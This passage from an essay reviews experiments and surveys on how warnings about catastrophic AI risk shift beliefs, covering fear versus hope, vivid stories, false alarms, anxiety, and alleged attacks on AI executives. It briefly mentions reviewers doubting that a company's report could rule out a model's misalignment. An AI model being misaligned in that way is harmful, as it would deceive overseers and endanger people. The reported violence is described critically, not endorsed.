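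A public lecture had a more uneven effect. On 11 March 2026, MIRI's Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that largely unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

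That figure makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints, so the median jumps 20 points when the middle person chooses the next range up. The mean rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer as before.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. The experts had presumably heard the arguments already, though ten people are too few to establish a pattern.

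The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees are in the main analysis. People answered the second survey straight after hearing a persuasive speaker, who also co-wrote the paper. The survey shows that an hour of argument can shift the views of interested newcomers, but not whether the shift lasts.

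### Fear, hope and a single victim

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article focused on the danger, one was hopeful, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

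The hopeful article produced the highest average support for a federal agency to regulate AI, but the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't show that hope wins more support for regulation than fear does, though people have summarised it that way. All three articles produced more support than no article. The frightening article produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to want one.

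The hopeful article also differed in more than tone, because it described promising efforts to reduce the risk. Roniger's analysis suggests that it won support partly by convincing readers that regulation would work and partly by being more credible. That fits the theory of fear appeals, and so does the finding that people who felt more fear supported regulation more. But the mixed article, which is closest to the recommended format of a threat followed by a remedy, didn't produce the highest perceived risk or the most support for regulation.

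Roniger admits, "I tested too many things without robust hypotheses". The study also used only one article for each tone, so any quirk of a particular article could have affected the results.

Tabi Ward led an honours project that compared two ways of presenting the same risk, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, and those about a single victim raised it slightly more, with a coefficient of 0.06 (p = 0.016). Almost all of the difference was associated with how vivid readers found the story. (The caption to one chart gives the opposite result for vividness,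 apparently because of a labelling mistake.)

This gives a little support to the Seismic Foundation's advice to tell vivid stories. The most compelling story described someone harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only story that was hypothetical rather than based on a news report.

Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Each read one randomly assigned text: a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, a sober passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, or an ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, and the texts' effects did not differ significantly, although readers rated Russell's passage the most convincing.

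Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. With groups that small, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about

2.8 × √(2 / 22) ≈ 0.84

standard deviations, nearly three times the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found. An emotional scenario could therefore have had an ordinary-sized effect on these experts without Field being able to see it.

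### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies varies how fully a warning explains the harm while keeping its emotional tone the same. It would take such an experiment to show whether leaving out the causal explanation matters to an audience, but nobody seems to have published one on AI.

| Study | What differed | What happened to the causal account |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Changed along with the subject |
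| Roniger | Fear, hope or both | Stayed broadly similar, while tone and remedies changed |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | One victim or statistics | Not what the team set out to vary |
| Hou and colleagues, main experiment | Human-like or neutral wording | Stayed the same |
| Field | Four texts by different writers | Changed along with everything else |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after one event | No second version to compare |

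Hou and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of alarming wording. In their main experiment, they gave 718 people explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems, in two versions with the same content. One version states that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other states that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". On 12 of 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its wording. That's plausible, but the result can't be extended to alarming language, because calling a program "smart" is very different from saying it will kill everyone.

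The missing experiment would need four versions of one short article. Two calm versions might say that AI "could cause long power cuts", and two alarmed ones that it "could plunge whole cities into darkness". One of each pair would add that the AI does this by finding flaws in the grid's control software faster than engineers can repair them. The other would have a neutral sentence of the same length. A separate group of readers would first rate how frightening each version was, to check that the explanation hadn't changed the tone.

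The researchers would then ask how likely the danger seemed, how credible the article was and whether readers supported a particular rule. They should also offer a chance to do something, such as emailing a legislator, and ask the questions again a month later. With 300 people per version, or 1,200 in all, they could compare 600 readers who got an explanation with 600 who didn't:

2.8 × √(2 / 600) ≈ 0.16

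They would probably detect an effect a little over half the size of the average fear appeal's without needing more participants than Roniger recruited.

It is hard to predict how people will respond when a warning explains how AI could cause harm. The explanation might make the warning more believable, or it might reassure people by showing where somebody could step in. It could also persuade them for a bad reason. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that forecasters thought the United States and the Soviet Union more likely to break off relations after a Soviet invasion of Poland than to break them off at all. A break for any reason includes a break after an invasion, so it can't be less likely. Supplying a cause made the prediction easier to believe, even though it also made it more specific. If explanations do make AI warnings more convincing, researchers would still have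 to check whether they make people's beliefs more accurate.

### Warnings that seem not to come true

People may stop listening if they keep hearing warnings and nothing happens. The AI experiments can't test this because they measure opinions right after a single exposure. In 27 of the samples Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed, researchers waited more than two weeks to measure the effects, and the averages were still positive (0.35 for messages that mentioned death and 0.46 for those that didn't). That suggests one message can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show how people react to another warning after several apparent false alarms.

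Weather forecasting offers better evidence. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more Americans in places where a higher share of recent warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths, presumably because fewer people took shelter. In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people decided whether to salt a town's roads using advice from a system that was sometimes wrong. Reducing false alarms slightly made little difference, but people followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability.

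A tornado warning expires within the hour, whereas a warning about AI may cover ten years. Suppose there really is a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly. The chance of getting through the first five years is √0.9, or about 95%. Someone who began with even odds between that risk and no risk at all should then give the risk a probability of

0.95 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%

Five years without a catastrophe should barely change the mind of someone who understands the warning as a probability over a long period. But a reader who remembers only "AI could kill us all" may well feel that the warning was wrong. It would help to give the probability and the period, and to say in advance what people should expect to see if the danger is growing.

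Some listeners hold earlier warnings against the people who gave them. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, for example, sceptics brought up the warnings about GPT-2. The public as a whole doesn't seem to have stopped paying attention, since Jacob Coxon's first post drew far more views than earlier resignations did. But views don't measure belief, and some viewers probably read the post to laugh at it.

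### Anxiety and trust

These experiments didn't measure whether participants were still anxious weeks later. Roniger asked which emotions people felt while reading, not whether they later lost sleep. Research on climate change gives some reason for concern. In a 2021 survey by Caroline Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, more than 45% said that their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. But the survey can't separate the effects of alarming messages from those of floods and heatwaves, or of understanding the problem. Some anxiety is also a reasonable response to a real danger.

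Alarming messages can make people trust the messenger somewhat less. Readers found Roniger's frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, and this lower credibility partly offset the effect of fear. One expert in Field's survey complained that the assigned text had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Readers of the Doomsday packet appeared to lose confidence in safety testing. An AI company might call that damage, but those readers may have moved closer to informed opinion, since METR's reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's report could rule out misalignment. The share of the Harvard audience who were very or completely confident in their own estimates rose from 17% to 28% in about an hour, although few specialists would claim much confidence in such estimates.

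### Threats and violence

Prosecutors say a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail over a fence at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April 2026. They say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, had written about opposing AI companies, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder.

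He pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. On 8 July a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police had also been looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack.

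*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a surge of violent rhetoric and threats against AI companies. It says officers found the suspect in the Altman attack carrying a manifesto that advocated killing the industry's chief executives and investors. Five days after that attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest.

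Alarming rhetoric could encourage such acts because someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone on Earth may see attacking them as self-defence. If the prosecutors are right about what the Altman suspect did, a manifesto about AI executives makes it plausible that ideas of some kind influenced him. But neither his opposition to AI companies nor the list of names shows which ideas those were, or where he got them. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, warnings about AI might have shaped what he feared without making him violent.

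People also have other reasons to hate AI companies. Ellis and colleagues report that a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to mutilate employees' children as "punishment" for a supposed theft, a grievance unrelated to extinction. The most widely seen warnings of 2026, from Coxon and Hubinger, came five months after the attack on Altman's home, so they can't have contributed to it.

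These warnings could lead to some violence even though nearly everyone who hears them remains peaceful. If a warning made one person in ten million violent, no survey experiment would detect the effect, but a warning that reached 100 million people would produce ten attackers on average. Investigators could learn more by working out what each suspect had read, when they read it, and whether their threats came before or after.

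Even if investigators traced an attack to a warning, that would not show that the warning was false or that its author was to blame. A doctor who truthfully reports that a factory is poisoning a river may enrage someone who then attacks the owner. The doctor's responsibility would depend largely on whether the report exaggerated the danger or encouraged violence. By the same standard, warning of extinction and calling for a law is very different from publishing executives' addresses.
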